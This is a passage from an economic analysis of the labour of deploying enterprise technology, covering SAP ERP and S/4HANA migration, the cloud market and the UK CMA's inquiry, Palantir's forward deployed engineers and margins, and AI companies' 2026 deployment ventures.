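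Integrators nevertheless charged high prices for a time because trained people were scarce. In INPUT's 1997 survey, customers choosing a services firm cared more about its knowledge of the software than its price. But the scarcity was unlikely to protect any one firm for long. Of 20 customers who said their integrator had failed to meet some of their needs, 13 thought another firm could have done the job. By 1999 an analyst told Datamation that companies had an enormous choice of experienced consultants, though their help was still expensive. This roughly fits Teece's argument about what happens when a skill stops being scarce.

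### Whether projects became easier

SAP and its partners tried to reuse what they had learned. Integrators built templates of ready-made settings for an industry, so that a chemical company could start from another chemical company's choices. Hewlett-Packard sold computers with R/3 already installed. In 1997 SAP introduced AcceleratedSAP, a collection of tools, templates and services that it believed had significantly reduced installation times.

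The early evidence is less encouraging. In 1994, INPUT's respondents reported that R/3 projects took more than 17 months. Its 1997 survey found an average of 20 months, and Hitt and his co-authors cited an average of 21 for ERP projects. The samples differ, and fewer than 4% of the 1997 respondents had used AcceleratedSAP, which was too new for most of them. The few that had used industry templates were not very satisfied with them.

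Costs seem to have fallen by the end of the decade. Analysts told Datamation in 1999 that Analog Devices' $21 million was far more than a similar company would then pay. They credited more stable software, better methods and tools that moved old data automatically. Companies also did less redesign before they began. Another reason was that many customers already had the PCs and networks that Analog Devices had needed to buy and learn to use.

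Average costs can also fall because customers change. By the end of 1998, small and medium-sized companies had more than 43% of SAP's installations. They had fewer sites and simpler needs, so their projects would have been cheaper even if installers had learned nothing. A fair test of whether installers had learned would compare engineer-days for companies of similar size and complexity in different years, but this is not possible with the published surveys.

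Cloud versions of ERP changed the work more than the templates did. The seller runs the software on its own computers, so the customer no longer has to set up servers and databases. In the most standardized versions, customers share the same code and cannot rewrite it, so they must adopt the built-in process or add a separate program. This reduces programming, but the company still has to clean its data, train its staff and agree on how to work. A company with unusual processes may have to change more of its organization than it did with R/3.

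### Moving to S/4HANA

Companies that run SAP's older software now face much of this work again. In 2015 SAP released S/4HANA, the successor to R/3 and its later versions. In 2020 it extended standard support for the last of the older products from 2025 to the end of 2027, and offered support until 2030 for an extra fee. According to the research firm Gartner, about 39% of the roughly 35,000 customers on the older software had bought S/4HANA licences by the end of 2024. Customers buy licences well before they start using the software, so the share that had finished moving must have been smaller.

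Moving to S/4HANA is more than an ordinary upgrade because it combines many financial records that the older software kept apart, and treats customers and suppliers as versions of the same kind of record. Programs that a company added over twenty years may depend on the old arrangement. S/4HANA also runs only on SAP's own database, HANA, whereas 72% of INPUT's respondents in 1997 ran SAP's software on an Oracle database.

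A company can convert its existing system, keeping most of its processes and history, or start afresh with standard processes and transfer only the data it needs. Conversion usually requires less reorganization but preserves old complications, while starting afresh repeats much of the original project. Either way, a technology in routine use for decades again needs a great deal of deployment labour, mainly because its seller has changed the product.

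The deadline also partly weakens SAP's hold on its customers. Suppose moving to S/4HANA would cost a manufacturer $10 million and moving to Oracle would cost $13 million. If the manufacturer could stay on its old system, leaving SAP would cost it $13 million. Once it has to move, leaving costs only $3 million more than moving to S/4HANA. SAP has a larger advantage with customers that can convert cheaply than with those that would have to redesign everything in any case.

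AI could reduce the labour of migration. Language models can explain old programs whose authors have left, suggest replacements for code that no longer works and draft tests. SAP sells AI assistants for its customers' programmers and consultants, and integrators use similar tools. Sellers promise large savings, but there appear to be no independent counts of the engineer-days that comparable migrations take with and without AI. Measuring the time saved on one task is a poor substitute, because people may spend that time checking the output or waiting for managers to decide.

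The older cost breakdown helps estimate the range of possible savings. Suppose consultants account for 60% of a project's cost and spend a fifth of their time on code. If AI halved the time they spent on code, the project would cost 6% less, and if it halved the time they spent on all their work, including interviews, process design and training, the saving would be 30%. The customer would receive that saving on a time-and-materials contract, while on a fixed-price contract the integrator would keep it until competition forced it to lower its next bid.

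## Cloud computing, sold first by self-service

Cloud computing lets customers rent storage and processing power in a provider's data centres instead of running their own machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began selling both in 2006, when large companies still spent more than a year and millions of dollars installing ERP software. AWS's customers could start without speaking to a consultant or even a salesperson. The market still became concentrated, which is a possible counterexample to the idea that concentration comes from vendors' engineers.

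### Storage and servers without a salesperson

AWS opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006. It charged 15 cents a month for each gigabyte stored and 20 cents for each gigabyte transferred, with no minimum fee, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006). Developers used S3 through a programming interface, a set of commands that their own software sent over the internet, and Amazon deliberately offered little more than commands to write, read and delete files. James Hamilton, an AWS engineer, later recalled in a post quoted by Computer Weekly that anyone with a credit card could get storage without the usual purchasing procedures.

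In August AWS began testing EC2, which rented out virtual servers for 10 cents an hour. The user chose a machine image, a ready-made disk containing an operating system and other software, and sent a command to start a server from it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta* quotes a researcher who needed 15 to 20 machines to process brain scans for just a couple of hours every few weeks. Two hours on 20 machines would have cost $4.

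Machine images also reduced the labour of installation. One developer could set up a combination of programs, and any number of others could start copies of it. AWS encouraged developers to build and sell specialized images, so outsiders could do some of the deployment work once for many customers.

Customers still had work to do. EC2 had no web page for managing servers until three years after its launch (kinlane, 2011, *History of APIs*), so early users had to be able to program. The transcription company CastingWords supplied its own labour when it moved to S3 after its only main server crashed, although Amazon had invited its founder, Nathan McFarland, to test the service. McFarland arranged for someone to fly to the San Francisco area, pull out the disks and bring them to him in Portland, where he loaded the data himself (Amazon's *The earliest AWS customers who helped build the cloud*).

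Vendors therefore did almost none of the deployment labour for such customers. Total labour was also modest, because many were small companies run by programmers, with few old systems to replace. In its 2011 letter to shareholders, Amazon still described AWS as a service that customers could start using by reading the documentation, without negotiating a contract.

### Why established companies needed more help

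An established bank or manufacturer had thousands of programs written for its own machines. The quickest way to move one was to copy it onto rented servers with few changes, which engineers call "lift and shift". But a program designed to run all day on a large server would still do so, and the company would lose much of the benefit of paying by the hour. Factory owners had made a similar compromise when they attached an electric motor to their old line shafts. Rewriting the program could save more money but took far more labour, and most mainframe programs could not run on ordinary cloud servers without conversion.

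Security also required work from the customer. A cloud provider protects its buildings and equipment, but customers decide which people and programs can reach their data. In 2019 an intruder exploited a badly configured firewall at Capital One, an American bank, and copied information on about 106 million people from its AWS storage. Companies had to translate access rules built up over decades into the provider's system and recheck them as staff added services.

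Large archives took a long time to move. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 93 days to send over a connection running continuously at one gigabit per second. In 2015 AWS began shipping customers portable storage devices that they could fill and send back. Staff who had maintained a company's own machines also had to learn to manage rented ones, and much of what they learned applied to only one provider.

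### Vendor teams, partners and subsidies

AWS built an organization to sell to these customers. It hired its own consultants, and in 2012 it set up a partner network to train and certify integrators. Its Migration Acceleration Program, begun in 2016, divides a move into assessment, preparation and migration, and offers credits and funding towards the cost. Microsoft and Google run similar programmes. According to a marketing page by Salesforce, whose software AWS uses to manage its sales, AWS plans a customer's "cloud journey" and organizes its sales and operations teams around that plan.

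Migration credits resemble the early discounts that sellers offer when they expect to profit from switching costs later. If AWS gives a manufacturer $1 million in credits and the manufacturer then spends $3 million a year on AWS, the credits cost AWS at most four months of revenue from that customer. The credits also make deployment labour harder to measure. Amazon doesn't report its consulting revenue separately, and even if it did, that figure would not include credits that pay for a partner's work.

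The best-known figures for services spending per dollar of cloud spending come from research firms working with the providers. Canalys estimated that partners could earn up to $6.40 for every dollar a customer spent on AWS. An IDC study for Google Cloud put partners' revenue at $5.32 per dollar in 2020 and forecast $7.54 by 2025. These estimates are not directly comparable with the lower figures in the ERP cost breakdowns, $4.40 to $5.25 of labour per dollar of software, because they include partners' own software and the continuing management of customers' systems, and leave out work by customers' own staff. The providers also use the estimates to recruit partners, so they have a reason to prefer a broad definition.

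The figures suggest that outside firms now earn a great deal from cloud customers, including large companies that could not do all the work themselves. Deployment labour by vendors and partners seems to have grown as the technology spread, because customers who were harder to serve arrived later. This suggests that heavy vendor labour is not simply a sign of an early stage. Cloud computing ran 36% of all workloads in 2025, the same share as companies' own data centres, according to an Omdia analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. AWS set up its $1 billion engineering unit in 2026, twenty years after S3 opened, but did so to deploy AI, a newer product.

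### Market shares and their trend

The table shows shares of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of each year, as estimated by Synergy Research Group. The 2021 figures come from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*, the 2025 figures from Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and the latest from Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

| Year | Quarterly spending | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Combined |
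|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $45 billion | 33% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 2025 | $107 billion | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% |
| 2026 | $168 billion | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

The individual shares for 2025 add up to 62% because of rounding. According to a footnote in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, the firm changed how it treats Microsoft between 2021 and 2025, so the first row may not be strictly comparable with the others.

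The three leaders' combined share has barely changed in five years, but Amazon has lost share to Google. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share fell because the whole market grew by 55%, partly through demand for AI. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, had 3% of the market, while Anthropic and the data centre company CoreWeave had about 2% each.

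The market's concentration depends on how the market is defined. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. For the worldwide figures of 2026 it is roughly 1,360, well below American competition authorities' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked separately at basic infrastructure, such as processing and storage, in a market covering Britain and the European Economic Area. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives AWS and Microsoft shares of between 30% and 40% each, and Google between 5% and 10%. Even the low ends of these ranges would put the index above 1,800.

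### Why a self-service market concentrated

The CMA attributed much of the concentration to the cost of competing. A provider has to pay for data centres, networks and servers before it can serve customers, and it cannot recover most of that money if it fails. Larger providers also have lower average costs. Customers care about the range of services, and this favours companies that can afford to develop many, such as AWS, which now has more than 200.

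None of these advantages requires engineers at the customer's premises. Self-service may even have strengthened them, since AWS could add thousands of small customers without hiring proportionally more staff, and those customers' use helped fill its data centres. Similarly, in electricity supply, economies of scale mattered more than the free engineering some utilities offered.

Switching costs also contributed, and customers' own programmers created many of them. A company can fairly easily replace a basic virtual server with another provider's, but replacing a database service that only AWS offers is much harder because every program that uses it may need changes. A developer who chose that service to save a few weeks' work could tie the company to AWS without meeting anyone from Amazon.

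Vendors' field teams may still have affected how concentrated the cloud market became. AWS, Microsoft, IBM and Google already held well over half the market when quarterly revenue passed $6 billion, according to Mission Critical Magazine's *Quarterly Cloud Service Revenues Top $6B As Growth Rate Increases*. Amazon's share was still rising when revenue reached $12 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40 Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017). By then AWS had employed consultants and trained partners for several years, and they may have helped it win large accounts.

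IBM is stronger evidence against the prediction. It had by far the largest services business of those four leaders, with consultants already working inside many of the world's biggest companies, yet its share has dropped to about 1%. Part of the fall may be due to IBM spinning off Kyndryl, the business that ran customers' computers, in 2021. Still, IBM's ability to supply deployment labour did not make up for having a smaller cloud.

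Cloud computing has not become a commodity either. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. Prices had risen for some cloud services and fallen for others.

#### Discounts and software licences

Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. Suppose a retailer expects to spend $10 million on cloud services and has committed $9 million of it to AWS. Until the agreement ends, it gains little by moving more than $1 million of that spending elsewhere, because it must pay AWS the $9 million anyway. The CMA nevertheless concluded that these agreements did not harm competition, because rivals could profitably match them. It reached a similar conclusion about free credits, but warned that they could become harmful if they grew.

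The CMA was more critical of Microsoft's software licences. Many companies depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, and want to keep using them in the cloud. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charged some customers of its own cloud, Azure. Customers also usually could not transfer licences they already owned to AWS or Google. They used certain Microsoft products far more on Azure than on the other clouds, and the CMA thought the licensing terms were at least part of the reason.

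If the CMA is right, Microsoft may have benefited indirectly from deployment labour done before the cloud existed, mostly by people outside Microsoft. Companies had spent years building programs around Windows and SQL Server, usually with their own staff or integrators. That work made them reluctant to give up Microsoft's software, which Microsoft could use to Azure's advantage through its licences. The studies of client/server computing could not detect this kind of lock-in.

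### How often customers switch or use several clouds

The CMA investigated from October 2023 to July 2025. It used data on providers' capacity, revenue and new customers, and commissioned the research firm Jigsaw to interview customers. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* explains that the CMA might give more weight to customers who had considered switching, since those new to the cloud might have no direct experience of the obstacles to switching.

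The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. At that rate, more than 90% would still be with the same provider after a decade. The CMA's summary does not define a switch, so it is unclear whether a company that moves one application and leaves a hundred behind would count. Many customers told the CMA that the costs of moving or using several clouds outweighed the benefits, and it found both commercial and technical barriers. The low switching rate alone would not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers have no reason to leave.

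Using several clouds at once, known as multi-homing, was more common than switching, though still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers did it more often but generally spent most of their money with one provider. A company that runs its website on AWS and its office systems on Azure is multi-homing but may be unable to move either one cheaply. The number of customers with two suppliers therefore overstates how many can easily use one to bargain with the other.

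Market shares can change even when few customers switch, because the market is growing so fast. British spending on cloud services grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 and reached £10.5 billion in 2024. Google can gain share by winning new projects even if almost nobody moves an old one to it. This fits Klemperer's argument that large shares can shrink when switching is costly, although the shares alone do not show whether AWS lost share for that reason.

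#### How much data-transfer fees matter

Providers charge "egress fees" for sending data out of their clouds. In 2006 transferring a gigabyte out of S3 cost as much as storing it for about six weeks. Both prices then fell, but the storage price fell further. By the early 2020s AWS's American list prices per gigabyte were about 2.3 cents a month for storage and up to 9 cents for transfer, so removing data could cost as much as storing it for four months.

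For complicated systems, the fee is still small compared with the cost of labour. Suppose an insurer stores 500,000 gigabytes and would pay 5 cents a gigabyte, or $25,000, to transfer them out. If moving its programs also took 2,000 engineer-days at $2,000 each, the labour would cost $4 million, and abolishing the fee would cut the total cost by less than 1%. A film archive with the same amount of data but only 20 engineer-days of work would save 38%. The CMA likewise found that the fees were a greater barrier for smaller customers and those with a high proportion of stored data.

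The fees matter more to a company that regularly sends data between clouds. If the insurer moved 100,000 gigabytes a month from one provider to another for analysis, it would pay $60,000 a year. The fees can therefore discourage a company from using several providers at once, even when they have little effect on its decision to switch.

### European rules and British pressure

The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, limits what cloud providers can charge departing customers. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* explains that switching charges currently cannot exceed the provider's directly related costs. From January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, although they can still recover the cost of transfers between clouds that a customer uses at the same time. Providers cannot require more than two months' notice, after which they normally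 have 30 days to complete the transfer.

Google, AWS and Microsoft began letting departing customers transfer their data for free in early 2024, before the Act's main provisions applied. In September 2025 Microsoft limited its charges for transfers between clouds to cost, and AWS published a register of the formats in which customers can export their data. The law has therefore changed the providers' terms, but there appears to be no published evidence yet that more customers have switched as a result.

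In Britain, the CMA's inquiry group recommended investigations that could have led to AWS and Microsoft being given "strategic market status", which lets the regulator impose rules on a company. Both companies rejected the group's findings and argued that the market was competitive and changing rapidly. Civo, a smaller British provider, was more receptive. Its chief commercial officer called the market "broken" in *Cloud services investigation* and blamed transfer fees, restrictive licences and poor compatibility between clouds.

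In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary changes on cloud services instead of opening those investigations. Under the changes listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies gave departing British customers 180 days to transfer data free, up from 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft, and extended the offer to customers leaving a single service. They also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. These connections save customers some of the engineering needed to run a system across two clouds.

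Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so in May the CMA began investigating its business software. Adshead (2026) reported in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* that 25 organizations supported designating the company. The Open Cloud Coalition, which includes Google, estimated the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year, but Google would benefit from tighter rules on its competitor.

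The CMA proposed the designation on 16 October, and a final decision is due by 13 February 2027. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with other companies' software (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). Also on 16 October, the CMA reported that both companies had made switching cloud provider easier but needed to do more, particularly to help customers manage logins and access across clouds. A full cloud investigation remains possible (Reuters, 2026, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*), and the CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

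AI may do more than the new terms to reduce the labour of switching. Microsoft released an AI agent in November 2025 that helps companies move from their own data centres to Azure, and the CMA expects similar tools to make it easier to move between clouds. The same tools could help the leaders attract customers who have not yet moved to the cloud, so easier migration would not necessarily reduce concentration. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to give the CMA figures on how many customers use the new switching arrangements. Low use would be hard to interpret, since customers might stay because they are satisfied or because rewriting their programs still costs too much.

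## Palantir and the forward deployed engineer

Cloud providers sold first to programmers and sent people to help large organizations later. Palantir Technologies, an American software company founded in 2003, did the reverse. Its first customers were intelligence agencies, and it put its own engineers to work alongside them. Those engineers were the first forward deployed engineers, a role AI companies have since copied.

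Palantir's software combines data that an organization keeps in separate systems, so that staff can analyse and act on it. Gotham, released in 2008, was for intelligence analysts, and military units later used it to investigate the makers of roadside bombs. Foundry, released in 2016, was for companies.

### From one customer's problem to a standard product

A forward deployed engineer alternates between customers' teams and the vendor's product teams. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, reports that Palantir expects these engineers to spend about a quarter of their time on customers' premises. Anjor Kanekar, who did the job for seven years, worked on Airbus's final assembly line.

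The engineer first finds out which problem is worth solving, then builds a solution from Palantir's software and the customer's data. If other customers have the same problem, the product teams write a general version and add it to the standard software. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020), the prospectus for its stock market listing, explains that engineers rotate between the field and product development to pass on this knowledge. A consultancy, by contrast, would normally charge by the hour and repeat much of the work for the next client.

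Connections to ERP systems are a likely example. In the second quarter of 2019, customers needed up to 45 days to connect their ERP data to Palantir's platform and start building applications. Palantir developed standard connections, and a year later some customers needed four days. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the 2019 figure is for the slowest cases and the 2020 figure is for the fastest.

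Turning custom work into a product saves labour only if enough customers can use it. Suppose an engineer needs 60 days to build a connection for one customer, and the product team can spend 600 days on a standard version that cuts the job to 10. The standard version saves 50 days per customer, so it recovers the 600 days after 12 customers. If customers' systems differ so much that it saves only five days each, it needs 120 customers, nearly as many as the roughly 130 Palantir had in 2019.

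According to Orosz, Palantir had more forward deployed engineers, whom it called Deltas, than other software engineers until 2016. That was 13 years after the company started and the year it released Foundry. The timing suggests that a standard product was replacing custom work, though Palantir may also have hired more product engineers for other reasons.

### Installation times and margins

Palantir reported that installing its software and starting work with a customer took an average of 14 days in the second quarter of 2020, less than a fifth of the time it took a year earlier. The fastest installations took six hours. These figures measure elapsed time, not the amount of work engineers did. Palantir said it also needed fewer engineers, but gave no number.

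The 14-day figure also excludes much of the work. Sales often took six to nine months and could include a pilot project that Palantir ran at its own expense. A customer that can see its data in the software may still lack a working application or a new way of operating. Palantir warned investors in the same prospectus that implementation could be lengthy. Its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) describes the software as ready "in days", which is too vague to show whether installation has become faster since 2020.

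Margins provide a longer record, but gross margin leaves out an important part of the labour. Palantir counts the cost of engineers who run pilots as a sales and marketing expense, not as a direct cost of its products. Its "contribution margin" is the share of revenue left after both kinds of cost, excluding share-based pay. Contribution margin is therefore the better guide to deployment labour, although it also reflects the cost of sales staff, advertising and cloud hosting.

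The table combines figures from the prospectus and the 2025 annual report with more recent ones. The 2026 margins are calculated from the first-quarter accounts in Palantir (2026), and the average for the largest customers comes from 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

| Measure | 2019 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 67% | 82% | 87% |
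| Contribution margin | 21% | 66% | at least 67% |
| Average revenue from the 20 largest customers | $24.8 million | $93.9 million | $146 million over 12 months |
| Share of revenue from those 20 | 67% | 42% | about 40% |

Palantir spent 93 cents of each dollar of revenue on selling to and serving customers in 2019, and 33 cents in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures include stock-based pay. They also include expenses other than deployment labour, so that labour must have cost less.

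Average revenue per customer fell from $5.6 million in 2019 to about $4.7 million in 2025, because Palantir gained hundreds of smaller customers, bringing its total to 954. Outside the top 20, the average rose from about $2.2 million to $2.8 million. Palantir has become less dependent on its largest customers, but the top 20 still provide two-fifths of its revenue.

Euromoney's *Corporate finance* mocked the contribution margin for ignoring other running costs. In 2019 Palantir spent another $626 million on research, development and administration and lost $580 million overall. The measure could also mislead about labour, because it no longer includes an engineer's cost once they move from the field to product development. Such moves do not explain the margin's rise from 17% in the first half of 2019 to 48% in the first half of 2020, because the cost of research and development staff fell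 slightly over the same period.

Higher revenue explains most of that jump. Revenue grew by $159 million between the two half-years, while the costs that count towards the margin fell by about $20 million. Travel spending fell by about the same amount, largely because of the pandemic. Palantir spent $19 million more on staff who supported customers and $13 million less on sales and marketing staff. It therefore earned almost 50% more revenue while spending only slightly more on the two groups combined.

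### How the economics of an account change

Palantir sorted its accounts into three phases at the end of each year. An account was in the "acquire" phase if it brought in less than $100,000 that year, usually because the customer was trying the software in a free or cheap pilot. An account that brought in more than that was in the "expand" phase if Palantir lost money on it and in the "scale" phase if Palantir made money.

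Comparing the phases in a single year shows little, because Palantir defined two of them by whether the account was profitable. The prospectus also reports the same accounts' results for the first half of 2020, which are more useful. The table gives each group's revenue and its contribution, which is revenue minus the costs of selling and service.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Revenue, 2019 | Contribution, 2019 | Revenue, first half of 2020 | Contribution, first half of 2020 |
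|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | $0.6 million | –$65 million | $18.8 million | –$14 million |
| Expand | $176 million | –$76 million | $161 million | $56 million |
| Scale | $566 million | $311 million | $296 million | $201 million |

Palantir spent an average of about $33 million per half-year on the acquire accounts in 2019 and almost exactly the same in the first half of 2020. Losses on these accounts shrank because the customers had started to pay. On the expand accounts, spending fell from about $126 million per half-year to $104 million, while revenue rose from $88 million to $161 million. Higher revenue accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement in revenue minus spending.

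Revenue from the scale accounts grew by only about 5% from the average half-year of 2019, but Palantir's spending on them fell by about a quarter, from $127 million to $95 million. These mature accounts became more profitable mainly because they needed less work, though some of the saving was travel that the pandemic had stopped. New accounts became profitable mainly because customers bought more.

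Accounts that lose money one year tend to do better the next by chance alone, which may explain part of the expand group's improvement. Chance should also have made the scale accounts do somewhat worse, but their margin rose from 55% to 68%, which makes it more likely that Palantir's costs had really fallen relative to revenue.

The pilots were a gamble for Palantir, which lost $79 million on customers in the acquire phase in the 18 months to June 2020. At the 55% margin of its mature accounts, it would have needed another $144 million of revenue from these customers to recover the loss. A quarter of them brought in 65% of the group's revenue in the first half of 2020, so most of the others were still paying little.

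Recent pilots seem to lead to large contracts faster. On the earnings call in November 2026, Palantir's chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, described an industrial materials company that went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a contract worth $29 million a year within about one quarter. A sports company went from $1.6 million to about $21 million a year. Taylor was choosing successes, though, so these examples don't show how many pilots fail.

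### An investment or a consultancy

Palantir's field labour can be read as an investment. The company called its field engineers "effectively an arm of our research and development efforts", and what they learned went into software that it could sell again. Customers also stayed. The 20 largest in 2019 had been with Palantir for an average of 6.6 years, and existing customers provided about 90% of the growth in the first half of 2020. By the second quarter of 2026, existing customers were spending 57% more than a year earlier, according to StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

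Palantir also wrote in its 2025 annual report that high installation costs, long sales cycles and the risk of failure keep competitors out, and that it seeks out projects with these features. Its reasoning is close to the prediction that heavy deployment labour leads to concentration.

The other reading is that Palantir was a consultancy for more than a decade and became a good business only when software replaced the costly labour of its engineers. The Generalist's *Palantir in 1 minute* described it in 2020 as part software firm and part consultancy. Peng (2020), in *Palantir Shows Its Cards*, noted that the company itself listed as a risk that customers might not accept a "product-based business model, instead of a labor-based business model". Palantir's revenue from 2008 to 2019 totalled $3.4 billion, but its accumulated losses were $3.8 billion by the end of 2019.

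On both readings, standard software reduced the labour needed per dollar of revenue. The readings differ on whether Palantir could have designed that software without years in the field, and on whether customers stay because of what the engineers built for them or because the product is good.

Palantir's recent growth fits both readings. Revenue was growing at 13% a year in the second quarter of 2023, according to The Information, and at 96% in the third quarter of 2026. Between those quarters, Palantir, which does not make language models, introduced software that connects them to an organization's data and applications. Supporters of the first reading can argue that years of fieldwork had prepared Palantir to make other companies' models useful, while supporters of the second can reply that the companies making the models created the demand.

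Palantir's margins had improved well before this boom. Gross margin was already 78% in 2021, according to edgar.tools, and has risen more slowly since. AI therefore seems to have increased sales of a product whose labour costs had already fallen. Growth may slow, since *Palantir Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the value of new contracts rose by only 6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

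Palantir also resembles the owners of scarce complementary assets in Teece's theory. Its customers can change the language model its software uses, and Taylor reported that the defence company L3Harris had done so. In preliminary results, an open model trained on L3Harris's own data outperformed the frontier model it had been using and cut costs by 95%. If models become interchangeable, more of the profit could go to the company that connects them to the customer's work.

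### What the filings can decide

Palantir's accounts are strong evidence that a vendor can begin with a lot of custom work and later earn high margins. They are also inconsistent with the idea that Palantir still mainly sells labour, although Fortune (2026) described its approach in August as selling customized AI services. Customizing a product can be profitable if most of the software is standard.

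Palantir's accounts are a limited guide to total deployment labour. The company said in its prospectus that mature customers become more self-sufficient and develop their own applications on its platform. Some of the work may therefore have moved to customers' staff, whose pay does not appear in Palantir's accounts.

Palantir's filings cannot show how firmly its customers are tied to it. Many contracts let the customer leave with three to six months' notice, so the legal barriers are low. Palantir's software runs on top of older systems instead of replacing them, so a customer could remove it and keep those systems. But the customer would lose the applications that its staff and Palantir's engineers had built, and rebuilding them could be expensive. Long relationships and rising spending are weak evidence of lock-in, as is the low switching rate in cloud computing.

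Palantir's success has not produced an obviously concentrated market. The company's 2019 revenue was less than 1% of the $119 billion that it estimated governments and large companies could spend on software like its own. In its 2025 annual report, it still named customers' own software projects as its main competition.

Palantir's history is also a poor guide to how often the method works. Suppose 100 software companies send engineers to their customers and another 100 rely on self-service, and five in each group become very profitable. Someone who studied only the most famous company in the first group might credit the engineers, even though both methods had the same success rate. A company that copied Palantir and ran out of money after six years would probably never have published a prospectus. The average of 6.6 years for Palantir's largest customers has a similar bias, because it excludes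 customers that had already left.

Few companies could have copied the method in full. Palantir's investors covered losses for 17 years, and its customers were large enough to justify the expense. Five engineers working for ten days at $2,000 a day each would cost $100,000. That is less than 2% of what Palantir's average customer paid in 2019, but twice what a smaller customer might pay in a year at $50,000. A fairer test of the method would follow every company that was sending engineers to its customers in, say, 2010, including those that failed.

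## The AI companies' deployment businesses since 2025

AI companies have adopted Palantir's method with much larger budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic already had engineers who worked with customers, and Amazon reported in June 2026 that its AI consultants had worked on thousands of customer projects in three years. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced deployment ventures or funds worth about $9.75 billion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic set up separate companies with outside investors, while the three cloud providers ran theirs internally.

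### Two companies with outside investors

On 11 May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns and controls, with more than $4 billion. The private-equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 partners, which includes other investment firms and the consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. The money will pay for expansion and buying other firms, according to OpenAI (2026).

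OpenAI's deployment company first bought Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that the deal would bring the buyer's staff to "hundreds" of forward deployed engineers, but gave no price. Three months earlier, Google Cloud (2026) had named Northslope among the specialist firms that would build practices around its Gemini models, so OpenAI's company was buying a firm that a competitor had expected to work with.

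Anthropic announced its services company, Ode, on 4 May with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) put the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone, and Hellman & Friedman are contributing around $300 million each, according to Parekh (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Committed capital is money investors have promised to supply when the company needs it, so Ode may have received only part of it so far.

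In July the company took the name Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) described it as a standalone firm built on Fractional AI, a small engineering company acquired in May, whose founders now run Ode. Millward (2026) reported in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* that Ode also bought Casper Studios in August, after the two had worked together for the same client.

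Ode mainly serves mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) explains that these customers lack the staff to build AI systems themselves, while integrators lead the work for the largest organizations.

### Three programmes inside cloud providers

Amazon has thousands of forward deployed engineers, according to Quartz, some newly hired and others moving from elsewhere in the company. Amazon plans for each engagement to end. The customer's engineers observe, then help to build the system, before running it on their own. Amazon leaves a "knowledge graph", a structured map of the customer's data that AI programs can use, in the customer's AWS account. The National Football League, an early customer, launched new products for fans within weeks.

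Microsoft announced its Frontier Company in July, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts. One example Microsoft gives is a system that lets users of the London Stock Exchange Group's software ask complex questions about financial data. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that the unit is not a separate company, seems to be a makeover of existing consulting groups, and may not have received new money. The Stack called forward deployed engineering a successful rebranding of professional services.

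In April, Google set up a $750 million fund to pay integrators, mainly consulting and software firms. It plans to spend the money within 12 months, according to Bloomberg's *Google Sets Up $750 Million Fund for Consultants to Adopt AI* (2026). The fund covers training, prototypes and incentives to use Google's AI. Google also places its own engineers alongside those of firms such as Accenture and Deloitte.

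### Announced money and engineers at work

| Venture | Money announced | Staff reported | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4 billion | "Hundreds" of engineers | OpenAI |
| Ode with Anthropic | About $1.5 billion | Roughly 160 | Standalone company with several investors |
| Amazon's engineering organization | $1 billion | "In the thousands" | Amazon |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000, not all engineers | Microsoft |
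| Google Cloud's partner fund | $750 million | No total | Google |

The amounts are not comparable. They include investors' capital, internal budgets, customer credits and payments to partners, and none of them measures deployment labour.

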